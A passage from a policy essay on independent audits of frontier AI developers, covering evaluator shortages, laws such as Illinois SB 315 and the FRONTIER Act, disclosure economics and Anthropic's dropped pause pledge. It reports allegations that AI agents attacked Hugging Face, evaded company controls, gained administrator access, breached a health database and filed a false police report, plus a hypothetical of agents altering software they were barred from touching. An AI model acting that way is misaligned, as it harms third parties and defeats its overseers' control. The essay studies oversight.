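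METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that it was struggling to find enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. CNBC counted fewer than 50 full-time employees on METR's website, while the leading developers employ thousands. METR listed 25 people as technical staff in November 2026. Sending six of them to each of the four companies in its Frontier Risk Report would take 24, leaving one to develop new tests.

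Not all of the growth elsewhere in the field adds auditing capacity. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round, but it builds benchmarks of how models perform on industry tasks and doesn't inspect developers. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, AVERI had raised $7.5 million at launch towards a target of $13 million for 14 staff.

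These figures mostly describe people who can test models. An organisational audit needs some of these specialists, for example to judge whether a company's capability tests were sound. It also needs people who can sample records, interview staff and trace a decision back to whoever made it, and accounting firms employ many of them. The shortage of model specialists therefore limits the number and depth of audits the field could run, but it can't explain why outsiders so rarely examined governance at all.

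### The companies' reasons for limiting access

The fullest industry account of the difficulties is *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are frontier developers. It covers outside assessments of models and expressly excludes broader auditing, so not all of its reasons apply to organisational audits. One of its principles is that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary". This is sensible for a test with a fixed question, but an organisational auditor has to look for problems that nobody thought to mention and can't say in advance which documents will contain them.

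Developers have raised several objections to wider access. Financial auditors and penetration testers have dealt with versions of all of them, although their clients' secrets are rarely as dangerous as an AI developer's.

**Trade secrets.** Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes information about computing and training as commercially sensitive. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information relevant to judging a model's risk can overlap with what developers consider crucial intellectual property. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

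Financial auditors accept much the same restriction. They read unannounced results and private contracts under a professional duty of confidentiality, and their working papers stay private. The published opinion reveals almost nothing secret, and the client can't rewrite it. This works because readers know the accounting standards, so they can learn a good deal from a short statement that the accounts comply. An auditor of a frontier developer has no shared standard, so has to justify a conclusion with details, some of which will be secret. Agreed criteria would therefore improve the audit and reduce the conflict over publication.

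Penetration testing is a less useful model because testers normally report only to the client that hired them. This protects the client's secrets, but the public does not learn what the testers found.

Full audits create a security risk because every outsider with access gives an attacker another way in. METR is an attractive target, and METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and attackers later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR and its security consultants believe the attackers reached no sensitive information.

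Evaluators can reduce this risk a good deal. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, refers to unreleased models by animal codenames even in conversation, and shows a model's outputs only to the researchers working with that model. It also holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, which covers the design of its security controls on a single date but not whether they worked over the following months.

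Penetration testers agree in advance which systems they may touch and when, and they often have to delete the client's data afterwards. An organisational auditor can go further by working entirely on the company's computers, as METR's team at Anthropic does, so that an attack on the auditor's own network would yield little. The auditor also needs much less access than a model tester to the most dangerous items, such as model weights or a version of the model without safeguards. Minutes and incident logs are sensitive, but a thief can't use them to run a model.

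According to Reuters, developers fear that embedded evaluators could take proprietary knowledge to a competitor. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

Large accounting firms routinely audit direct competitors. They use separate teams that may not share client information, and accountants remain bound by confidentiality after they change jobs. Penetration testers sign similar agreements. A rule barring one person from auditing two rival companies would fit this practice. Applying the rule to whole organisations would remove much of the small supply of evaluators, and METR could no longer work at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Having company observers sit in on interviews is a worse solution for an organisational audit, because an engineer is unlikely to criticise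 a manager while a colleague takes notes. AI researchers already move between developers, and they carry far more technical knowledge than someone who came to read incident reports.

One reason full audits are uncommon is delay. The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating a developer's tests takes substantial time and computing power, and that manual attacks on safeguards are slow. Work by outsiders also takes up the company's staff time. Anthropic once said that working with METR had required significant science and engineering support.

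The objection that audits slow developers down is strongest for tests that have to finish before a release. Financial auditors do much of their work during the year while the company operates as usual, and clients schedule penetration tests for weeks that suit them. An auditor checking whether a company followed its release procedure over the past six months doesn't have to hold up the next release. The audit would still take up employees' time, and a finding might lead the company to delay something, but that delay would be due to the problem the auditor found.

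### Immature methods and missing criteria

The companies' best objection is that nobody knows how to do full audits well yet. The Frontier Model Forum points out that frontier capability tests have no technical standards, so assessors design them differently and the results are hard to compare. Independent researchers share the concern in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results are meaningful outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says that widening an evaluation from one model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, introduces more sources of variation.

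Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, thinks that mature risk management could easily take decades to develop, as it has in other industries, while AI companies release products without waiting for complete analysis. He accepts that premature rules, or even premature pressure to follow voluntary standards, could be badly designed and obstruct progress, but proposes that companies develop safety practices the way they develop products, by putting out an early version, noticing what goes wrong and revising it. He wants critics to focus less on the lack of rigour in early versions and more on how often a company revises its framework and whether it lists and eventually resolves the open questions.

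Karnofsky's argument about companies' own safety commitments also applies to audits. Accountants were auditing railway companies in the nineteenth century, long before their profession had common auditing standards. Penetration testers find real weaknesses without an agreed pass mark. An early AI auditor could likewise take a developer's published framework, check whether the company did what it promised, and list the promises that were too vague to check. The developer could then make the next version of the framework more precise.

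Immature methods also affect some parts of an audit much more than others. An auditor can find out whether anyone reads the monitoring logs without a science of evaluation, but needs one to judge whether the company's deception tests would catch a deceptive model, and Mallen and Reuel find that science inadequate.

If audits start early, readers may mistake a weak audit for a strong one. The METR commenter in 2024 wanted to avoid giving companies such unearned credibility. An early auditor can limit the problem by reporting specific findings and not giving a general verdict on the company. Auditors should keep their conclusions modest while criteria are missing, but the lack of criteria is a poor reason to keep them out.

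### Who could pay

The field has no settled way to fund outside examination. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "to a degree, the problem, as always, is money." METR relies mainly on donations and takes no money from AI companies, although it uses large amounts of free computing credit from them. Anthropic is paying Faculty, Accenture's AI business, directly for its work, but says that in the long term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

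Donations can support pilots, but routine audits need annual income. A developer that wanted an audit could easily pay for it. AVERI's target of $13 million for a staff of 14 gives a rough idea of what a small specialist team costs, and CNBC reports that leading developers have raised tens of billions of dollars. It is harder to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they examine. That dependence is a serious problem for the quality of audits, but accountants have the same problem and their clients still pay them every year. Lack of money therefore explains less of the shortage than Venkatasubramanian's remark suggests.

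### Buyers, investors and insurers

Brundage expects that markets could create demand for audits without any new law. When AVERI launched, he said that large businesses using AI for critical work might refuse to buy from a developer that hasn't been audited. Insurers that cover business interruptions might ask for independent evaluations before insuring a company that relies heavily on AI, and insurers of AI developers could do the same. "Insurance moves fast," he said. One of AVERI's funders is the AI Underwriting Company, which suggests that at least one company in the insurance business takes the idea seriously.

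So far this is mostly a forecast. NPR and CNBC attribute the pressure behind the autumn arrangements to incidents, departing researchers and public argument about regulation, not to demands from customers or insurers.

Buyers have understandable reasons for asking so little. A bank that wants to use a model from Northmere, the invented developer, worries about its customers' data and about service failures. Northmere can satisfy the bank's purchasing department with a security certificate and a system card. The four hundred unwatched copies inside Northmere might one day cause serious harm, but mostly to people other than the bank. A single bank also has little bargaining power over a supplier with one of the few leading models, and it can't easily switch to an audited competitor because no competitor has had a full audit.

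Investors bear more of the loss if a developer has a disaster. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in Global Security Mag, argues that models going rogue are "an actual business risk" and that good oversight helps a company last. But current shareholders also profit from fast releases, and an unfavourable audit shortly before a share sale could lower the price of their shares. Reuters describes both Anthropic and OpenAI as seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings.

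Insurers set premiums from records of past losses, and Karnofsky noted in 2024 that there were no case studies or statistics for estimating how often the gravest AI risks occur. The incidents of 2026 supply some cases, but still far too few to price a catastrophe. When insurers can't price a risk, they can exclude it from the policy or cap the payout instead of investigating it. They would start asking for audits if they expected the findings to predict claims.

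Several developments could strengthen demand for audits. If a group of banks or government departments put the same audit clause in their contracts, a developer could not dismiss it as a single customer's request. If a developer listed on the stock market, its new investors could sue over misleading statements about risk and would want someone to have checked those statements. An expensive incident for which customers could claim damages would give insurers a loss record and a reason to ask for audits.

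The wording of the demand would also matter. In the White House Accord, the companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and a developer could argue that a model test meets that commitment. A bank could be more specific and ask Northmere for an outside report on how Northmere uses and monitors its own models internally.

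## What laws and voluntary agreements require

Legislators can create the demand for audits that buyers, investors and insurers have not. Illinois did so in July 2026, and a bill in Congress would go further. Public discussion of such laws often confuses four duties:

- publishing a safety framework and, usually, following it;
- reporting serious incidents to an authority;
- admitting outside evaluators to test models or safeguards;
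- undergoing an audit.

A company could fulfil the first three duties completely without anyone checking whether it keeps its own rules. The table shows which duties each main instrument imposes. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill.

| Instrument | Publish a framework | Report incidents | Admit outside evaluators | Undergo an audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No, but must disclose their role | No |
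| New York RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | No, but must disclose their role | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | Yes | No, but must disclose their role | Yes, from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Mainly to the regulator | Yes | Under the Code, with exceptions | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes | Yes | Licensed verifiers, for the largest developers | Yes |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | No | No | An evaluator or an auditor | An auditor or an evaluator |

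### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is much the same. Neither state requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

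A California developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty, but the state has no routine way of finding out. It has to learn of a violation from the company's own reports, an incident that becomes public, or an employee who speaks up.

Two other California bills are sometimes described as audit laws, though neither would require a developer to hire an auditor. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, from the same year, would create a state register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct.

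### Access for outside evaluators

The American state laws deal with outside evaluators mainly through disclosure. A large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk and, when it releases a model, how far they were involved. None of the three states requires a minimum amount of time or access. NPR reports that SecureBio had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before its release, while a voluntary standard for evaluators suggests that at least 20 are often necessary. Four days would satisfy a disclosure rule if the company accurately disclosed the evaluator's involvement.

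The EU goes somewhat further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning those large enough to affect society as a whole. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to use independent external evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta refused. The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. NPR describes outside evaluation in the EU as a recommendation, which is right about the Act's general rule but leaves out the Commission's power.

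The EU's Digital Services Act requires annual independent audits of the largest online platforms, but the EU has no comparable requirement for annual safety audits of AI developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the platform audits with the new Illinois requirement.

Federal reviews of AI developers in the United States are voluntary and cover only their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements that allow CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before and after release. In June, President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to their models. The White House had cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Officials and companies discussed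 a framework for these reviews in August, but SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported no plan to publish the details.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies this requirement to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each company must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

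The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must be competent and have experience of employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety, but doesn't need a state licence. The Act also requires the audit to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Frontier AI safety has no such standards yet, so the first auditors will have considerable freedom in how they work.

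The company must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The clause does not mention staff or computer systems, so an auditor has a clear claim to see a monitoring log but a weaker claim to question the engineer responsible for reading it.

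The auditor's report must state whether the company "substantially complied", explain any material departures and recommend improvements to its compliance processes. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The auditor must describe the methods and information used, disclose conflicts of interest and sign the report.

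Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, neither of which is entitled to the full report. The company may redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, and it has to describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The Act gives the auditor no right to dispute them, though METR negotiated that right with Anthropic.

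The Act calls for an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10, on safety frameworks. That section lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, such as danger thresholds, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use. The company has to describe its approach to each one and then follow it. The Act sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be and doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the company chose a sensible threshold.

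The result of an audit therefore depends largely on the wording of the framework. Suppose Northmere, the invented developer, promises that an engineer will review the monitoring logs every day. An auditor who finds that nobody reads them must report the failure if it is material. If Northmere promises only to keep logs, it has kept its promise even if nobody reads them. The auditor could still criticise weak internal controls, but under the Act, auditors assess controls to find out whether the company can follow its framework, not whether the framework would prevent a disaster.

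Law firms disagree about what the audit covers. Skadden and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describe an audit of compliance with the Act generally. DLA Piper (2026) and Wilson Sonsini limit it to the framework provisions, which fits the words "this Section" better. Section 10 also covers transparency reports, summaries of internal risks and a ban on misleading safety claims. But incident-reporting deadlines and whistleblower protections are in other sections, so the mandatory audit doesn't have to test them.

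The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales. An unfavourable audit report is not itself a violation, but breaking the framework is. A candid auditor could therefore give the attorney general evidence for a case. The threat of a fine also gives companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

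Illinois will start requiring frameworks and audits on the same day. It also set no deadline for completing the first audit, so the public may not see a report until well into 2028 or later. However, most of the companies concerned already publish frameworks under California law, and an auditor could begin by examining how those companies have followed them.

Federal legislation could replace the Illinois audit. The Act lets a developer comply through a federal law that Illinois officials have designated as equivalent, but that law must also require third-party audits. Congress could also override state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft federal law that would restrict state legislation for three years.

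### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, turned one part of that draft into a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July, and it was still pending there in September. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

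The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, provides for two examinations, one of which is an annual compliance audit much like that of Illinois. The audit would apply to frontier developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor would check whether the company followed its framework and would have access to staff and systems as well as records. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so companies would have less freedom to write one that is easy to follow.

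The other examination would assess adequacy. In addition to the compliance audit, companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period would each have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough, including for models the company uses only internally.

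Verifiers would report to the government and the company simultaneously, at least every six months. They would have to describe any material limit on their access, a right Apollo Research had to negotiate at OpenAI. The company would then have 14 days to tell the verifier how it is responding to any recommendations, and the verifier would have seven more days to judge whether the response is adequate. If a verifier discovers that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it would have to report this within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use.

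This examination is much more demanding than the Illinois audit, but its standard is vague. Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. Nobody can estimate the benefits or the risk with much confidence, and a company that expects its model to cure major diseases could use this test to defend a large risk.

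The public would get redacted versions of both reports, and the government could obtain full copies. Violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million per day. Both sets of thresholds require revenue as well as spending, so a laboratory that spends billions on research but sells nothing would be exempt from both examinations, and also from the Illinois audit.

**OpenAI's position.** OpenAI supports the requirement for independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, which also includes the power to suspend a model and daily fines. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, expressed this support at a meeting with lawmakers in Washington, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. CBS describes an outside organisation judging whether a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough, which corresponds to the adequacy assessment.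 By supporting this, OpenAI concedes more than it would by supporting a compliance audit.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal framework, had already included third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the proposal reads as a list of obligations, even though its main requirements, including audits, depend on earlier steps that OpenAI doesn't spell out. The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this problem by requiring the Commerce Department to write licensing rules before verifiers begin work.

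### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. The companies agreed to:

- monitor their models' capabilities and alignment with robust internal controls, and prevent unintended hacking;
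- empower an internal team to ensure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended";
- have an independent board committee oversee this work and receive the assessors' reports.

The external assessment covers the company's controls, so it could become an organisational audit. But testing whether controls work "as intended" lets whoever designed them set the standard. If Northmere intended only to store its logs, a system that stores them would meet that standard. The Accord also sets no deadline or frequency, does not require publication, and names a committee of the company's own board as the recipient of the assessor's report.

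The Accord establishes neither a common auditor nor a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies agreed to develop standards together, and the text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The Accord currently creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

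### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who is covered | What an outsider examines | Who may examine | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million revenue | Nothing compulsory | Anyone the company invites | No outside report required | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Nothing compulsory | Anyone the company invites | No outside report required | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
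| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers above $500 million revenue | Compliance with Section 10, and internal controls | Competent third party without a financial interest | Company; redacted copy to the state and public | $1 million, then $3 million | Audit from January 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code | Developers of models with systemic risk | Models and their risks | Independent evaluators under the Code; the Commission or its experts under the Act | European AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
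| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Above $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in three years | Compliance with the company's framework | Competent third party without a financial interest | Company, then government; redacted copy to the public | $1 million per day | One year after enactment |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | Above $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in three years | Adequacy of framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards | Licensed verifier | Government and company together; redacted copy to the public | $1 million per day | One year after a licensed verifier is available |
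| White House Accord | Six signatories | Whether controls work as intended | Independent auditor or evaluator | Board committee | None | Signed September 2026, no deadline |

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, as would the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California and Illinois shorten the limit to 24 hours, as would the federal bill.

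The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets deadlines that depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The White House Accord doesn't require incident reports.

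The definition of an incident can matter more than the deadline for reporting it. In Illinois, the theft of model weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the same condition applies to a loss of control over a model. If someone copied Northmere's weights, the 72 hours might not start until somebody got hurt. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition from both categories, so Northmere would have to report the theft even if nobody was hurt.

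The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how the federal bill could widen reporting duties. Nobody is known to have been injured, so under the Illinois definition OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers could still be disputing whether that test was met when the 72-hour reporting deadline passed. Under the federal bill, a loss of control would be enough to require a report.

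## Why companies may understate risk

An incident-reporting deadline only helps if the company recognises the incident and describes it honestly. Safety frameworks and system cards depend on the company's honesty in the same way. The main reason to be wary of them is an argument about incentives, with four premises:

1. A company gains when it releases a model.
2. People outside the company bear much of the harm if the model is dangerous.
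3. The company controls most of the evidence about the danger.
4. The staff who judge the danger answer to people who gain from the release.

If all four hold, the company's published account of its risks will probably be more reassuring than one a disinterested expert would write from the same evidence. Any particular statement may still be accurate, and this tendency can exist without anyone being dishonest.

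### How well the premises hold

Brundage and colleagues describe developers as pursuing capability, speed and market position while also deciding when their own systems are too risky to release. The same conflict of interest exists before release, because a company can gain by hurrying training, testing and internal deployment, and harm can happen at those stages too. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during a test. A company would lose customers and face lawsuits after a disaster, which gives managers a reason to be careful. That reason is weaker for rare disasters, because a manager who shortens a test benefits right away and will probably never see the harm.

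There is good evidence that outsiders bear some of the harm. In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, alleging that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Developers can be harmed too. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access.

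How much of the evidence a company controls depends on where the harm happens. OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face, so it could hardly have kept the attack secret. But a near miss inside a company may leave no evidence anywhere else. Companies therefore have the most control over evidence of near misses, abandoned tests and internal deployment, and an organisational audit particularly needs that evidence.

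On the fourth premise, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews whether safeguards are sufficient. The index also found it unclear whether any body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Someone has to make the final decision in any company, and a safety team can still persuade a chief executive, so reporting lines don't show how often leaders overrule warnings.

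Brundage and colleagues write that safety teams face internal pressure to test less or approve a model early so that the company can meet its release date. They cite one example and don't estimate how common this is. SecureBio had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model, which would fit a rushed release, but a company with plenty of time could also give outsiders four days. The evidence for this pressure is therefore suggestive. An auditor could get stronger evidence by comparing the original test plan with the tests that staff completed.

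### Understatement without lying

A company can understate a risk in several ways, and most of them don't require a lie. Northmere, the invented developer, could do any of the following:

- Lie. Managers know that nobody reads the monitoring logs, but they tell customers that staff read them daily.
- Test narrowly. Northmere tests its public chatbot thoroughly and never tests the four hundred unfiltered copies inside the company. Every result it publishes is accurate.
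- Use soft wording. The model completes three out of ten simulated cyberattacks, and the system card mentions "some limited ability in certain settings".
- Disclose late. In March, engineers discover that the copies have changed software they weren't supposed to touch. Northmere mentions this in November, long after the release that the news might have delayed.
- Fall into groupthink. The safety team has approved six models without a disaster. When a new engineer asks who reads the logs, everyone sincerely believes that somebody dealt with this years ago.

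Brundage and colleagues draw the last idea from organisational psychology. Members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings together, until nobody can easily raise the possibility of failure.

A law against false statements would cover the lie and perhaps some of the soft wording. It would do little about narrow testing, because Northmere published nothing false. Groupthink is even harder to prove, because there is no email in which anyone decides to hide anything. An outsider can help with narrow testing by asking why the company didn't run a particular test, and with groupthink by reading the same results without the team's history.

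### Why voluntary disclosure can fail

Safe companies should want to prove that they are safe. Two economics papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), show that when proof is free and credible, this incentive is enough to make nearly every seller disclose, because buyers treat silence as a bad sign.

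Suppose there are three equally common kinds of firm. Buyers who knew how safe each firm was would pay 90 for the best firm's product, 50 for the middle firm's and 40 for the worst firm's. Buyers who can't tell them apart pay the average, which is (90 + 50 + 40) / 3 = 60. If proof is free:

1. The best firm proves its safety, because it then gets 90 instead of 60.
2. Buyers now know that a silent firm is either the middle or the worst one, so they pay (50 + 40) / 2 = 45 for its product. The middle firm can get 50 by proving its safety, so it does.
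3. Only the worst firm is still silent. Buyers work out which one it is and pay 40, so silence gains it nothing.

Boyan Jovanovic's *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982) studied what happens when firms must pay to prove the quality of their products. Suppose three firms sell products worth 90, 50 and 40, and buyers pay the average of 60 when no firm offers proof. If proof costs 20, the best firm buys it, because it keeps 90 − 20 = 70 instead of 60. The price of a silent firm's product then drops to 45, the average of the remaining two. Those two firms still stay silent, because the middle firm would keep only 50 − 20 = 30 if it bought proof, and the worst firm would keep even less. If proof costs 50, the best firm also stays silent, because it would keep only 40 after buying proof and can get 60 without it.

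| Cost of proof | Best firm keeps | Middle firm keeps | Worst firm keeps | Firms that buyers can identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90, with proof | 50, with proof | 40, with or without proof | All three |
| 20 | 70, with proof | 45, silent | 45, silent | The best |
| 50 | 60, silent | 60, silent | 60, silent | None |

At some costs in between, the outcome depends on what buyers expect. If proof costs 35 and no firm has it, the best firm would keep 55 by proving its safety and 60 by staying silent, so no firm goes first. But if buyers already expect the best firm to have proof, they will pay a silent firm only 45, and buying proof becomes worthwhile. Frontier developers may be in the first situation. None of them has had a full audit, so a bank learns nothing about Northmere from its lack of one, though one prominent audit could change what buyers expect.

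A frontier developer that uses an audit to prove it is safe has to pay the auditor and risks delays, leaked secrets and findings that a prosecutor could use. The proof also has to be credible, which is difficult when buyers can't tell a demanding audit from a flattering one. And buyers can't infer that a company is hiding bad results unless they know it has the relevant evidence, because a company that never ran a test can truthfully report that it found no problem.

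A more basic problem is that prices don't include harm to third parties. Suppose the best firm's internal agents impose an expected loss of 70 on third parties, while the middle firm's agents impose none. Buyers still pay 90 for the best firm's product and 50 for the middle firm's, so the best firm earns more even though its product is worth only 20 to society after subtracting the harm, compared with 50 for the other. Even if firms could prove at no cost how much harm their agents cause, it wouldn't help, because no buyer would pay extra for that information.

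Jovanovic concluded that sellers in his model spend too much on proof. In the example, the best firm pays 20 mainly to take money from the other two, and the three firms together keep 160 instead of 180. His conclusion doesn't apply when the information leads a company to fix a danger or protects people outside the sale. The case for requiring audits of frontier developers therefore rests mostly on harm to outsiders.

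### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge is a clear example of competition changing a company's safety commitments. In 2023, it published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how the framework set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

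Version 3.0 removed this commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic instead promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a TIME article. The company no longer promised to pause when it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic publicly explained why it narrowed its safety pledge. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also cited heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" (quoted in Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*).

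This argument has some force. If Anthropic stopped and its rivals did not, the danger to the public might hardly change, and a relatively cautious company would lose influence. But every rival can use the same argument. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, some citing competitors. Outsiders also can't tell whether a company believes the argument or merely finds it convenient, because the company would say the same thing either way.

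The pledge had always been less binding than many people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments, but concedes that it was easy to get a different impression. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credits the policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. But he thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and now relies on arguments it finds reasonable.

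The change supports the first premise, since the disadvantage of falling behind was enough to make Anthropic withdraw its central safety promise. None of this shows that the company understated a risk. Its stated reasons were about competitors and regulation, and it didn't need to claim that its models had become safer.

Anthropic has promised to do less in response to findings of high risk, and this may have made its risk reports more candid. Under the old rule, a finding that a model had crossed a risk threshold could stop the company's main business, so staff had a strong reason to place the model just below the threshold. Such a finding would now disrupt the business less. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has sections on regular risk reports and external review.

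### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. The state makes them "on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but does not claim to know them first-hand.

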